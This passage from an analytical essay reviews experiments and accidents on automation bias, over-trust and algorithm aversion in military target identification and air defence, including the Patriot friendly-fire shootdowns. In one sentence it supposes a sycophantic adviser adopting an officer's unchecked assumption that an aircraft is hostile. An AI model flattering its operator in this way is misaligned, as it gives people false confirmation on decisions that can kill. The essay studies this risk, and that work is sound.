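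In Skitka's next experiment, 48 students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs, with both members of a pair responsible for monitoring. The co-pilots also solved multiplication problems, as a stand-in for navigation and radio work. On average, the crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions, and having a second person made no significant difference to either number. The experiment does not support assuming that two people at a console will check twice as much, although an air-defence team might share the officer's work more effectively than students who had just met.

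These students met the aid's mistakes repeatedly, so they could learn from them. An officer's adviser, however, might work for months without a visible fault. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues studied the first failure after people had repeatedly seen the automation work correctly. They separated wrong advice, which they link to automation bias, from missing advice, which they link to complacency. An anticipatory adviser can fail in either way, by offering the officer a wrong plan or by offering none when she needs one.

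### When the software recommends a decision

The harm from a failure also depends on what the software was doing for its operator. Suppose the adviser displays only the unidentified aircraft's speed and height and a list of flight plans that might match. The officer has to combine these to decide what to do, and she may notice a wrong entry because it does not fit the rest. If the adviser displays a finished intercept plan, she can act on it without combining the information herself, so she may miss the error.

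*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) compared one form of automation that only supplied information with three that also recommended decisions. Eighteen people chose which friendly unit should attack which enemy target. Overall, the automation was right either 60 or 80 percent of the time.

When the advice was right, people decided faster than they did by hand. When the automation was 80 percent reliable, wrong advice reduced accuracy more if the software recommended decisions than if it only supplied information. At 60 percent reliability, both kinds of automation reduced accuracy. People using the more reliable recommendations may have stopped examining the underlying data, and so had less to fall back on when a recommendation was wrong. The experiment had only 18 participants, too few to measure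 the difference precisely.

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments, found a similar pattern. It ranked the automation in each experiment by how much of the work it did, dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. As automation did more, people generally performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. They also understood the situation less well. These losses were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing an action.

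Most tactical advisers are designed to recommend a target or a course of action. The officer still makes the formal decision, but she may no longer do the thinking she would need to make it alone.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that researchers can use experimental data of this kind to predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways nobody can deduce in advance, so they would rather base design principles on studies of complex workplaces. Their objection applies strongly to an air-defence network, where operators, radars and several commands affect one another. The meta-analysis gives designers a good reason to worry about recommendations, but they cannot use it to predict how many more wrong labels an officer will approve.

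### Trust and use among Army aviators

Most participants in the older experiments were not professionals. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) tested 17 active-duty US Army aviators, who had flown an average of almost 2,200 hours. Each completed four simulated trials of about five minutes, simultaneously monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources.

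The aviators could hand any of these tasks to automation at any time. The simulator also prompted them to do so when their performance on a task fell below a threshold. The automation was 70 percent reliable in two trials and 90 percent reliable in the other two. Before the trials, the aviators filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in technology, and after each trial they filled in another about their trust in this automation.

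Neither questionnaire predicted how long the aviators left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted or how often they accepted a prompt. The task and the workload mattered more. The aviators were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management, which need constant adjustment, than communications or system monitoring, and they were more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high.

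The aviators' answers to a trust questionnaire were not enough to predict what they did. Drnec and colleagues found similar mismatches in earlier research. Trust may still influence use. In a sample of 17, even a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship.

The automation's reliability did not detectably affect how much the aviators used it. Ranes and colleagues suggest that 70 percent reliability may have seemed good enough to people with four tasks to do. A five-minute trial may also be too short to notice the difference in reliability. In Lee and See's terms, the aviators' use of the automation had poor resolution, because it did not track a threefold difference in error rate.

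Using the automation was generally a good decision, since each additional 10 percent of use went with an improvement of about one point in the task score. Using it did not make the work feel easier, which Ranes and colleagues take as a sign that the aviators kept monitoring the automation while it was on. If so, they had not become complacent. But the researchers measured how much the aviators used the automation, not whether they checked it. They also recorded the aviators' eye movements, which might have settled the question, but left them out of the published analysis.

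### The question she no longer asks

None of the automation in these experiments anticipated its operator's requests. An adviser that does so might reduce checking in another way, because the officer no longer has to put her intention into words. When she types a request such as "plan an intercept of the hostile," she may notice that nobody has established that the aircraft is hostile. If the plan arrives first, she only has to recognise it as what she wanted, and she can approve it without ever having stated the assumption behind it.

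This is only a hypothesis, because no published experiment appears to have compared how often operators check advice they asked for with how often other operators check the same advice given unasked. Skitka's aid always gave its instructions unasked, so her results cannot separate the effect of having an aid from the effect of not having to ask.

The Army study comes closest, since it compared automation that aviators switched on themselves with automation they accepted after a prompt. The aviators left it on longer when they had switched it on themselves. This might mean that people are more reluctant to give up help they asked for, which would count against the hypothesis, or that the aviators asked for help with the tasks that needed it longest. Either way, they could have left the automation on and still checked it.

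The aviators' response to prompts is more worrying because, if officers also accept more offers when they are busy, they will approve early plans most readily when they have the least time to check them.

Framing a question may not do much good. The officer may type "hostile" without thinking, and a sycophantic adviser may then adopt her assumption. Many consoles would let her request a plan by pressing a button, without wording a question at all. An early plan also saves time. If typing the request and waiting for an answer takes 30 of her 240 seconds, she could spend those 30 seconds on the flight plans instead.

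An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing three groups of officers the same plans at the same moment. One group would type a request, another would press a button, and the third would do nothing. Some of the plans would contain a wrong label, and the researchers would count how many officers opened the flight plans and how many caught the mistake. If only the typing group checked more, the benefit would come from putting the request into words. If the button group checked just as much as the typing group, the benefit would come from taking the initiative.

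The researchers could not have the third group record their intentions beforehand, because writing down an intention itself frames the question.

### When checking less is sensible

Calling an operator complacent requires some standard of how much checking is enough. Merritt and colleagues point out that some researchers infer complacency from an operator's error itself, which makes the explanation circular. They also note that giving more attention to manual tasks may be rational, particularly when an aid is highly reliable. An officer with time to check only a fifth of the adviser's labels will miss about four-fifths of its mistakes, even if she uses her time as well as anybody could.

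The classic experiments rarely provide that standard. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people caught more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing, but they also had good reason to watch it more closely, because its past performance was a poor guide to the next ten minutes. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and no real aircraft was at risk when they followed a wrong instruction. Checking the gauges may have taken more effort than avoiding a mistake was worth to them.

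Copying an aid can also be a reasonable strategy for someone who finds the task hard. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 36 students to sort shapes with an aid that was right either 82 or 50 percent of the time. They excluded four students who got fewer than half of the difficult shapes right when the better aid was wrong, because they judged that these students were not engaging with the task. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how people combine information, but a student who always copied the better aid would have been right 82 percent of the time, and may have done worse alone.

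Checking can even make the final decisions worse. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which people working with an automated aid under time pressure did worse than the aid alone. Suppose the adviser labels 95 of 100 aircraft correctly. The officer checks every label and corrects four of the five mistakes, but she also overturns 5 percent of the correct labels, or about five. That leaves about 94 correct labels, slightly fewer than the adviser's 95. Her checks would improve the total only if she overturned fewer than about 4.2 percent of the correct labels.

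The total is a poor measure when some mistakes do far more harm than others. If she wrongly changes "hostile" to "unknown," she may lose a minute calling the aircraft again, which could matter a great deal in an attack, but correctly changing the label on an airliner may save everyone on board. Her checks could be well worth making even if they slightly lowered the adviser's overall accuracy.

The case for checking less also depends on how well she knows the error rate. Suppose she has checked 300 labels and found no mistakes. An adviser that gets 1 percent of labels wrong would produce 300 correct labels in a row about 5 percent of the time (0.99 to the power of 300), so she cannot confidently rule out that rate, which would mean about 50 mistakes in 5,000 labels. If she had largely stopped checking and looked at only 30 of the 300, she could not confidently rule out an error rate of 10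 percent, so she would have little evidence that it was safe to stop.

A sensible officer would also reduce some checks more than others. She can leave the reliable, low-stakes fuel calculations alone, but the "hostile" labels deserve more of her time because a mistake there could kill people. If only 10 of the week's 200 labels are "hostile," she can check all of them in ten minutes. In another 20 minutes, she could check 20 of the remaining 190, chosen at random, for attackers the adviser has missed.

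This takes 30 minutes instead of 200, and the random sample gives her a fair but rough estimate of how often the "harmless" labels are wrong. A complacent officer may spend the same 30 minutes checking whichever labels appear when she is free. She will then check least during the busiest parts of her watch, which are likely to include any attack.

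## What experiments on target identification and strike decisions found

An air-defence officer may decide that an aircraft is an airliner and then find that the adviser has marked it as hostile. Several teams have recreated this situation by asking people to identify a target, showing them an adviser's answer and letting them change their own. Their results vary widely. Students and online volunteers usually changed their answers when a robot disagreed with them at random. US Army cadets at West Point rarely followed wrong advice from an AI, and Israeli military personnel tended to reject a targeting aid's recommendations.

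### A robot that disagreed at random

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of drone warfare. Participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said whether it had been marked enemy or civilian and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot gave its own answer, and participants answered and rated their confidence again. Finally, they chose whether to fire a missile or withdraw. Each participant did this 12 times without learning whether any of the answers were right.

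The robot told participants that it was programmed to process such images but could make mistakes, and that the final decisions were theirs. It could not actually process the images, and it disagreed with each participant in half the trials, whether or not the participant was right.

To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a drone strike. They also told them that sparing enemies would lead to civilian deaths, so participants could not protect civilians by never firing.

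| | 135 students in a laboratory | 423 US adults online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among the students and 24 among the online adults. The robot disagreed in only half of the 12 trials, so the overall loss was probably about 9 points for the students and 12 for the online adults. Even so, the online adults would have been right about 65 percent of the time if they had ignored the robot, but with its advice they were right about 53 percent of the time, little better than guessing.

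Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people have a strong tendency to overtrust unreliable AI. The participants did trust the robot more than its performance warranted, since its advice was worthless. It is less clear that they reasoned badly, because they had almost no way to tell that the advice was worthless.

The robot disagreed with participants in six of 12 trials, but this need not have made them doubt its accuracy. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100. Someone who took this to mean a 55 percent chance of being right, and assumed that the robot was right 90 percent of the time, would expect it to disagree in 46 percent of trials (0.55 × 0.1 + 0.45 × 0.9), or five or six times in 12. Their mistake would have been to assume that the robot was so accurate when they had only its description of itself to go on.

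In the laboratory, participants who kept their answer after the robot disagreed had an average initial confidence of 66, compared with 49 for those who changed it. Participants were also more likely to change an answer if it was wrong, so they seem to have had some sense of when they were mistaken.

In both experiments, people were less willing to change "civilians" to "enemies" than the reverse. If officers respond the same way, a wrong label of "airliner" could sway them more easily than a wrong label of "hostile". That difference would protect airliners, but it could let an attacker through.

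### Human likeness and perceived intelligence

Holbrook and colleagues also tested whether people defer more to a machine that resembles a person. In the laboratory, about half the students worked with a life-sized humanoid robot that turned its head, gestured and changed its facial expression. The others saw the same robot projected on a screen. The robot's physical presence made no detectable difference to how often students changed their answers.

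The online adults worked with one of three virtual robots:

- The animated humanoid spoke and gestured, and people reversed 67.9 percent of their answers when it disagreed.
- A machine with cameras spoke the same words without a human body, and people reversed 68.9 percent.
- The same machine explained the task aloud but then gave its answers only in a text box, and people reversed 65.1 percent.

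Conversation therefore raised the rate at which people deferred to the machine by three or four points, and a humanlike body added nothing. The machine with the text box most resembles an adviser on an air-defence console, and people still deferred to it about two-thirds of the time. These results lend little support to Johnson's view that anthropomorphism will be critical to how soldiers work with AI, at least for a task as impersonal as sorting images. Human likeness might matter more if the adviser had to judge another person's intentions.

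People who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to change their answers to match it. On a scale from 1 (terrible) to 5 (perfect), the online adults rated the robot's ability to do the task at 3.78 on average and their own at 2.85. Holbrook and colleagues infer that people changed their minds mainly because they thought the robot was competent. However, participants gave these ratings after the task, so those who had deferred to the robot several times might have rated it highly to justify having done so.

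The robot always answered after the participant rather than anticipating them, so the study cannot show whether people overrate the intelligence of a machine that predicts them. It does show that people can think highly of a machine's judgement without any evidence that it is good.

### Experience with AI in nine countries

An officer's response to an adviser may also depend on how much she knows about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this with 9,000 adults in Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden, France, the UK and the US, and in cities in China and Russia. Participants identified aircraft, received advice that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answers.

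Kahn and colleagues summarise the results as showing that automation bias varied with people's AI background in a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. On this account, a little experience of AI can lead people to rely on it too much, while more experience brings their trust closer to its real performance. If officers follow the same pattern, one who has just finished a short introductory course may be more prone to automation bias than one who has used AI systems for years.

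The curve shows only a correlation. Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background in AI rather than varying it, and people who seek out AI may differ from others in many ways. Their measure combined familiarity with AI, experience of using it and factual knowledge. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the results for people with a strong AI background are weak evidence about those who know how AI works.

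### West Point cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared the cadets with the 702 people from the nine-country sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten more aircraft, five easier and five harder.

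After most of their answers, participants received advice from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The researchers described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random. Participants saw a reminder of their first answer, then confirmed or changed it. Like the robot, the adviser did not anticipate participants' decisions, because its advice came after their first answers.

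The main comparison covers AI advice on the easier aircraft, which participants could check against a guide to the three features. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 percent of these trials and civilians in 9.0 percent. When Kahn and colleagues adjusted for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI, the rates rose to 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians.

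The adjusted rates are higher mainly because they count only trials in which the advice was wrong. The lower rates also count trials with correct advice, where this mistake was impossible. The cadets followed wrong advice in 20 of 516 trials, or 3.9 percent. If the advice was wrong in half of those trials, they followed it in 20 of 258, or 7.8 percent, which is close to the adjusted rate.

Even the adjusted rates may understate the influence of wrong advice. There were only two possible answers, so wrong advice contradicted only people whose first answer was right. In the practice trials, cadets identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly and civilians 52 percent. If they were as accurate in the later trials, cadets gave way about 11 percent of the time when wrong advice contradicted them (8.3 ÷ 0.77), and civilians about 35 percent (18.2 ÷ 0.52). These are rough estimates, since the practice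 trials had no time limit, but they suggest the gap between the groups is wider than it first appears.

### What might explain the cadets' results

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training with AI helped the cadets, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. Civilians identified only 52 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have got them 50 percent, so they had good reason to accept help. The statistical model adjusts for practice scores, but these are a crude measure of ability because each person's score is based on only five aircraft.

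The groups also took part three years apart, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and AI tools became far more familiar in that time. Fewer than half of the 529 cadets invited took part, and those who did may have been more interested in the subject than the rest.

The cadets had more AI background on average, but within the combined sample this background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. This is some evidence against the idea that experience explains the gap. It does not refute the curve that Horowitz and Kahn found, because a test for a steady rise or fall can miss a pattern that rises and then falls.

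Cadets scored slightly higher than civilians on an overall measure of trust in AI, yet they followed its wrong advice less than half as often. They were enthusiastic about its uses but doubtful about its accuracy. More cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by about 7 percentage points, whereas civilians leaned towards agreement by about 27 points. A general trust score can hide such a difference, which is one reason it may predict reliance poorly.

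The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the civilians in the comparison group showed no such difference. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that the cadets were better calibrated, and the cadets did respond sensibly to what they had been told. But the advice was equally likely to be right whether or not the adviser was described that way. An officer who responds to claims about testing will be well calibrated only if the claims are true and the tests covered her task.

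### How often people rejected good advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 percent of trials and civilians in 45.1 percent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. These percentages probably include many trials with nothing to reject.

The paper describes an analysis of advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of trials suggests that the analysis also included advice that agreed with it. The 236 cadets each identified five easier aircraft, making 1,180 trials. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives about 524 trials with AI advice of any kind. The analysis includes 516, far more than expected if it had covered only contradictory advice.

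If the advice was correct in 258 of the 516 trials and the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, the cadet and the adviser would already have agreed in about 199 of the 258. Keeping the same answer in those trials would have meant accepting the advice, but the analysis appears to count it as rejection because the cadet did not switch. Subtracting these 199 from the 229 reported rejections of correct advice would leave about 30 real rejections out of 59 disagreements.

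On this estimate, cadets rejected about half of the advice that would have corrected a mistake. That is still a lot, but it differs from the paper's finding. The similar figures of 44 and 45 percent therefore do not show that the two groups were equally averse.

Kahn and colleagues point out that a person may also keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the adviser. True aversion also requires the advice to be better than the person's own judgement, but the adviser was right half the time, while the cadets were right 77 percent of the time in practice. The cadets would generally have done better to ignore the adviser, although they could not have known this.

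Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) describes stronger evidence of aversion, from two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion despite widespread fears of automation bias, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

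The large sample and realistic software make this study more relevant to the air-defence officer than a survey of students would be. But people can trust the AI to have found the right target and still reject the strike because they think it would kill too many bystanders. Rejecting the strike would be algorithm aversion only if they would have accepted the same recommendation from an equally reliable human analyst.

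The Israeli system recommended targets, but the description doesn't suggest that it predicted what its operator wanted. An adviser that made such predictions might provoke less aversion because it would less often propose something the operator opposes, but this would be an improvement only if the operator's objections were wrong.

### Finding threats on the seabed

Kahn and colleagues say that their results provide the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. This claim is hard to accept as it stands, because at least one earlier study measured how often active-duty military personnel accepted false cues from software. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues published that study, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, in June 2025, almost a year before the West Point paper.

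The 36 people in the analysis had formal training in finding threats on the seabed. They searched sonar images in four sessions over about 24 hours without sleep. In three of the sessions, software drew dashed circles around possible targets. The participants accepted or rejected each circle, then recorded what the object was and how confident they were. They could zoom in, measure objects and adjust the contrast, and they had up to three hours for each session.

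The personnel accepted 21 to 27 percent of the false cues, depending on the session, and rejected 17 to 22 percent of the correct ones, so neither error was clearly more common. While they were still alert, the software did not detectably help them find the main targets; they found about 79 percent with or without it.

Participants' trust fell from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale between the early sessions and the last one, possibly because they were tired or had spent longer with imperfect software. Yet they still accepted and rejected cues at about the same rates. Their confidence in their own false alarms also rose, which is worrying because commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate.

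The study does not show how many of the false cues people accepted because of the software, since some of the objects may have looked so much like targets that people would have picked them without a circle. In the West Point experiment, people gave an answer before they saw the advice, so a changed answer is much better evidence that the advice influenced them. Smith and colleagues had already measured a form of automation bias, since accepting a false cue is an error of commission. Kahn and colleagues could still defend the narrower claim that they measured how wrong AI advice changes decisions that members of a military population have already made.

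In a related experiment, reported in *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Wilson, Long and colleagues, 2022), 22 Army drone operators flew an hour-long simulated mission. While they searched a crowded area for an important target, software alerted them to possible armoured vehicles, which they had to confirm or rule out. The alerts were right 90 percent of the time for half the operators and 70 percent of the time for the others.

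Two standard trust questionnaires showed no difference between the groups. But on one item, operators with the more accurate software agreed more strongly that they would believe the system over themselves when uncertain. That is a sensible response to better software, but it could lead an operator to accept one of its rare mistakes. The evidence is weak, because the pandemic kept the researchers from recruiting the 34 operators they wanted, and one difference among several comparisons can easily arise by chance. Wilson and colleagues did not report how often operators accepted false alerts, so their experiment does not undermine the West Point claim.

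The software in both experiments offered cues without waiting for a request. It used sonar images or a scripted scenario to estimate where a target might be, but it did not anticipate what the operator was about to do.

### What officers say they would trust

*Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) surveyed service members about AI systems they had not used. They considered working with AI in a hypothetical war between the United States and a comparably powerful enemy, and many questioned the merits of doing so. Their trust depended on the machines' technical specifications, how effective the machines seemed and how closely regulators oversaw them.

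Modern War Institute's *Trust but verify* explains that Lushenko varied nine attributes of the technology, including how the military would use it, for what outcomes and with what oversight. Varying the attributes at random lets a researcher estimate how much each one affects people's answers, which is more reliable than asking people what matters to them, because they may not know.

Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, applied a similar method to strategic-level decisions. In October 2023, he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which educate experienced officers for senior posts. Their trust again depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

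These surveys suggest that officers' trust in AI depends on what a particular system does and who supervises it. But no respondent received any advice, so the surveys provide no evidence about whether an officer would follow a mistaken label. An officer could insist on strict oversight in a survey and still approve an early plan without opening the list of flight plans. The surveys also did not test an adviser that anticipated its operator's intentions.

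### Why the results differ

The percentages from these experiments are not directly comparable because the robot figures are shares of all disagreements, whether the robot was right or wrong, while the aircraft and seabed figures cover only wrong advice.

| Task and participants | Could they check the advice? | Feedback on accuracy | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone strikes, students and online adults | Only from memory | None | Reversed 58% and 67% of answers when the robot disagreed |
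| Aircraft, civilians | Yes, against a guide | During practice | Followed 18% of wrong advice |
| Aircraft, cadets | Yes, against a guide | During practice | Followed 8% of wrong advice |
| Seabed, trained personnel | Yes, by examining the image | None described | Accepted 21–27% of false cues |

Being able to check the advice is probably a large part of the explanation. Once the symbols had disappeared, people in the drone simulation could compare the robot's answer only with a faint memory, whereas people identifying the easier aircraft could look at the wings and tail again. Kahn and colleagues also included harder aircraft with one feature completely hidden, but they left these out of their analysis of wrong advice. Comparing the easier and harder aircraft would show how much being able to check matters.

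Task difficulty has a similar effect, because people who are unsure of their own answer have more reason to accept someone else's. Holbrook and colleagues deliberately made their task hard enough to leave people uncertain. Much of the deference they found may be specific to difficult tasks, although officers are likely to want an adviser's help most when they are uncertain.

Feedback can teach people how good they are as well as how good the adviser is. A cadet who had just identified four out of five practice aircraft correctly had a reason to keep their own answer when the adviser disagreed. Participants in the drone simulation had only one practice trial, in which the robot agreed with them, so they began the real trials with no evidence of their own ability.

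None of the experiments put lives at risk. The cadets, for example, earned bonus points worth 0.1 percent of their course grade. Imagined harm still seems to have affected people. The Israeli personnel resisted the AI most when collateral damage was high, and Holbrook's participants were reluctant to change "civilians" to "enemies". Higher stakes may make people resist advice to use force more than advice to hold back. That resistance would not protect the officer from a label that wrongly marks an attacker as harmless.

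Training may help too, but it does not guarantee good calibration. Although the seabed specialists knew their task well and had hours to check, they accepted about a quarter of the false cues. Their images contained many objects that resembled targets, and these may have been harder to judge than a wing tip in a clear picture.

These conditions all changed together between experiments, so nobody can say how much each contributed, but they give some idea of when an officer is most at risk. An officer with a clear radar picture and time to open the flight plans is in a position closer to that of the cadets identifying the easier aircraft. She is closer to the people trying to remember a symbol they saw for less than a second if the enemy is jamming the radar and the airliner has no flight plan on record.

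### When the adviser agrees

Both the robot and the West Point adviser gave advice only after people had answered. An adviser that anticipates the officer may show its plan before she has made up her mind, so she has no judgement of her own to compare with it. She might then be easier to mislead than the participants were. But people who have already answered may take disagreement as a correction and give in, whereas an officer who has not yet answered might examine the evidence afresh.

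An adviser that predicts the officer well will usually agree with her, but the experiments provide more evidence about disagreement. Holbrook and colleagues do report that when the robot agreed, participants kept their answer in about 98 or 99 percent of cases, and their confidence in it rose by an average of 16 points in both experiments.

The students had no good reason to be more confident when the robot agreed with them, because it agreed at random. A student who was right 72 percent of the time was no more likely to be right when it agreed. If an officer reacts the same way, an adviser that anticipates her plans could make her more confident in almost all of them, including those based on her mistakes. The drone simulation cannot show whether she would then check less, because its participants had nothing to check.

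## Overtrust and its opposite in military operations

Military accidents provide evidence of how people use automated systems when lives depend on them. This evidence is harder to interpret than an experiment because investigators have to reconstruct what operators believed from recordings and testimony. Investigators and reporters in these cases don't describe any operator who thought a machine had read their mind, or any software that anticipated what its operator wanted. The cases are therefore evidence about how operators rely on automated systems and check their output, but not about whether operators believe these systems can read their minds.

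### A Tornado mistaken for a missile

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that can identify and engage targets largely on its own. On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. A symbol on its radar display wrongly identified a British Tornado jet descending to its base in Kuwait as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, flying straight towards the battery.

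The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains the mistake. Patriot's software used very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The Patriot crew electronically asked the object to identify itself but got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that gave the pilot and navigator no warning. Coalition aircraft also used a second, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment.

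The Patriot crew knew little about the friendly aircraft around it. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a nearby battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. It fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

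The British inquiry listed eight contributory factors. Most had nothing to do with trust, but one was that the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, without focusing on how to identify false alarms. The crew had followed its rules of engagement. US Central Command agreed, and found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

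### Two accounts of the Hornet

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to his carrier in an F/A-18 Hornet. Published accounts differ on what the system displayed and what led to the launch.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's account of the shootdown. One battery mistook the Hornet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which labelled the flight path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery made the same mistake and decided that the supposed missile was heading for the battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made operators at all three posts "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered two missiles launched.

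Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, gives a different account. Hawley, an Army psychologist who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, attributes the missile track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had put the launchers on standby so they could take a second look before any shot. The officer directing the batteries ordered the launchers back to "ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which Patriot fires unless somebody stops it, so the order started an engagement. The interceptor's seeker found the Hornet while searching for a ballistic missile.

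Neither account gives the time available for the decision. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not terminating the engagement after launch, but Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley also thought a reprimand was unjustified, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

If Central Command's version is right, the operators treated each other's reports as independent confirmation. Both batteries used the same type of system and could easily have made the same mistake, so their agreement was weaker evidence than it seemed. In Hawley's version, commanders had already begun to distrust the automation, and the officer either did not know or forgot which mode the batteries were in. Somebody who trusted Patriot much less could have given the same order.

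### How the Army came to trust Patriot

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) traces the crews' trust to decisions made years earlier. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for fitting equipment to its users.) A series of tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify what it tracked. Developers did not fully correct the problem, and trainers did not teach crews about it. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 strengthened the belief that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles.

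The Army also put inexperienced people in key positions and drilled them in routines. Its own inquiry concluded that the crews' training was too limited for such a lethal system. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had declined.

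Patriot's record in 1991 was also less reassuring than many in the Army believed. A 1992 report by the General Accounting Office, quoted in an article in the AI Incident Database, found that a software problem had prevented a battery at Dhahran from tracking and intercepting a Scud. The error grew the longer the system ran.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, thought that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but not the war in Iraq. In 30 days, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. That is only one shootdown per 20,500 sorties, but US crews made 11 engagements, so 18 percent were against friendly aircraft. If the crews had engaged 900 missiles and made the same two mistakes, that share would have been about 0.2 percent. To judge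 how often a "missile" label is right, an operator therefore needs to know how many missiles the enemy is firing as well as how well the software works.

All nine of the US crews' successes were against ballistic missiles. The only target they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. One case is too few to estimate an error rate, but success against ballistic missiles was no evidence that the software could recognise anti-radiation missiles. The crew that shot down the Tornado on 22 March could not have known these totals. The Army had years of test results, so it had much more reason to doubt the software.

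### Too little trust after the shootdowns

After the loss of the Hornet, the Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot units, barred crews from firing without specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get authorisation, so Hawley concludes that the decision "took Patriot out of the fight".

This was disuse by an institution. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine ballistic-missile engagements successful and the ninth a probable success, but the new rule largely gave up this protection against ballistic missiles. The Air Force had good reason to act, because a false ballistic-missile track had just led to a pilot's death and coalition aircraft were still flying. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, but if it had, the rule could have led to many deaths.

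Disbelieving a machine can also be the right decision. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged that a computerised warning of an American missile launch was false and did not alert his superiors. His judgment was correct, so it was not a case of algorithm aversion. His success does not show that officers should generally ignore such warnings, since the same decision could have been disastrous during a real attack.

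### The airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was flying from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The crew had misread or overlooked correct data from the ship's combat system, Aegis, though writers often cite the case as an example of overtrust in a machine.

The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recordings with the crew's testimony. Aegis showed the airliner climbing steadily, but several crew members remembered it descending:

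| Distance from the ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Altitude one crew member recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
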